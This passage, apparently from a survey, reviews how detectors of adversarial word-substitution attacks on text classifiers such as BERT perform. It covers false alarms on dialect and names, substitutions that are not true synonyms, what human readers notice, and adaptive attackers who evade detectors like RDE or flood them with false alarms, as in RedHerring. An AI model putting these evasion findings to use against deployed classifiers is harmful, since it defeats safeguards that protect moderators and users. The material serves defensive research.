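FGWS's 51% rate comes from a DistilBERT that classified only 55.7% of SST-2 sentences correctly, so it reflects that classifier more than FGWS. With the other classifiers, FGWS flagged 9% to 16% of SST-2 sentences. WDR's high rates on short reviews are not caused by one bad classifier, and a moderator would probably stop reading its alerts.

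### Names, jargon and dialect

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some writers. Suppose 5% of clean texts come from people whose vocabulary is unusual for the training data, and the detector flags 40% of their texts but only 8.4% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 10%, which matches the tester's target.

A detector's scores probably depend on the kind of text used to test it. Surnames, drug names and regional words can all be rare in a classifier's training texts, and FGWS tries to replace rare words. RTD-Guard also tends to mask names and rare terms, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing or masking these words probably does little harm in film reviews, where adjectives usually express the opinion, but in news the name of a team or a company may be the best clue to the topic.

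Dialect could be a worse problem, because a reviewer may express praise in words that the training texts rarely contain. Replacing or masking such a word could easily change the model's answer, since the rare word is also the one that expresses the opinion. If the detector then discards these reviews, it removes dialect speakers' opinions from the results.

Zhu and colleagues remark on names but do not measure how often such words cause false alarms. A search found no measurements for names or jargon, and it did not cover dialect. The test would only require sorting clean texts by author or vocabulary and calculating a false positive rate for each group.

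### Are the synonyms really synonyms?

The attacks are supposed to replace words without changing the meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) checked this on the benchmark's own attacks against BERT on AG News. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores the senses. In "I highly recommend it", it could replace "recommend" with "commend", which fits, or with "urge", which is a synonym only when "recommend" means pushing for something.

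PWWS replaced 26,600 words, and only 20.2% of the substitutes matched the sense of the original. Another 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word. In one news item about a poisoned politician, "a scientist who analyzed his blood" became "a scientist who analyzed his lineage". Attacked texts have six or seven replaced words on average, so nearly all of them must contain at least one bad substitute. The exact percentages depend on software that identifies each word's sense and will sometimes be wrong.

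Attacks that use word vectors or BERT start from even worse candidates. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates from each source and sorted them using WordNet. These are the average numbers:

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Form of the same word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
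| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

WordNet doesn't list every acceptable substitute, so the last column includes some good ones. But the filters that should remove the bad ones work poorly. Chiang and Lee found that sentence encoders gave almost the same similarity scores to synonym and antonym substitutions.

When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, TF-adj's grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors. They found that TF-adj often changes only a word's ending, because different forms of a word are close together in the vector space and the checker misses many of the resulting mistakes. So although TF-adj is stricter about meaning than the other attacks, it doesn't reliably produce natural English.

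### What readers notice

Results from human readers are more mixed. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge over 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks on DistilBERT. One question was whether a review was positive or negative. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label for the attacks most relevant here.

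| Text | Label matches the original |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% |

With two possible answers, 55.4% is close to chance, so for many of BAE's texts it is unclear whether the classifier made a mistake. TextFooler does much better, even though Morris and colleagues found that its edits often fail to preserve meaning. Both results can be true because a garbled review can still be recognisably negative.

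*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a more favourable result for synonym swaps. Its annotators gave the same sentiment before and after a swap for 85% of ordinary examples and 71% of examples chosen because the classifier was vulnerable to the swap. The check used only 100 attacks, constructed by a different method, but it is a reason not to dismiss every substitution as invalid.

Even when the edits leave a text's correct label unchanged, people often notice them. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues identified 60.3% of attacked texts as computer-altered. Morris and colleagues asked judges to tell real short reviews from attacked ones. The judges were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TF-adj, compared with 50% for guessing.

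Many of the visible errors are ones people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts from TextFooler and the Genetic attack, a grammar checker found "a" or "an" before a plural noun 294 times, compared with 20 in the originals. A detector that learns to spot errors like "a grates, lanky flick" may be useful against today's attack programs, but its score doesn't show whether it would catch a careful writer's change from "offers" to "proffers".

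Bad substitutions help some detectors more than others. Perplexity's AUROC on AG News falls from 0.886 against TextFooler to 0.659 against TF-adj, while RTD-Guard's falls only from 0.984 to 0.975. RTD-Guard may be detecting the wrong word endings that TF-adj leaves behind, which would make TF-adj an easier test for this detector than its strict rules suggest. Nobody has checked this by scoring RTD-Guard on valid substitutions alone.

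Bad substitutions can also make detection harder, because an edit that reverses a sentence's sentiment may leave nothing odd to detect. Counting that as a missed attack penalises the detector for the attack's failure to preserve meaning. A fairer benchmark would have people check the labels first and drop or separate the texts whose meaning had changed.

### Attackers who know about the detector

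The benchmark's attacks target only the classifier. Yoo and colleagues also tested RDE on IMDb against attackers who knew how RDE worked but couldn't see the model's parameters. RDE's AUROC fell by about 0.03 with BERT and by 0.05 to 0.06 with RoBERTa, while FGWS and perplexity scored slightly higher than in the ordinary test. Against PWWS with RoBERTa, FGWS reached 0.953 and RDE 0.920, although RDE had scored higher than FGWS in the ordinary test.

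Those drops look small partly because AUROC averages over all thresholds. In Yin and colleagues' similar test on Yelp, RDE lost more than half of its detections at 10% FPR.

Yoo and colleagues recovered some of the loss by briefly retraining the classifier on 80 ordinary attacked texts. This raised RDE's AUROC against the informed attackers by 0.01 to 0.03 and barely changed the classifier's accuracy on its normal task.

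Attackers with full access to the model could evade RDE, but their texts contained more grammatical errors, had higher perplexity and strayed further from the original meaning. Yoo and colleagues argue that human readers or a detector that doesn't use the classifier's hidden representation could catch these texts. This supports combining detectors that rely on different signals, though they did not test a combination. Zhu and colleagues report no test of RTD-Guard against attackers who know about it, so its lead applies only to attackers unaware of it.

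An attacker might also want the detector to raise too many alarms, so that moderators stop trusting it. *RedHerring Attack* tests such an attack, using edits that trigger the detector while the classifier still answers correctly. On average, the share of texts passed as normal fell by 39 percentage points for WDR and UAPAD and by 62 for FGWS. A simple check on the classifier's confidence undid much of the damage without retraining.

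The paper counts all these alarms as errors, which they are for a service that cares only about wrong answers. But the texts had been edited, so the alarms are correct for a company that wants to discard every altered review.
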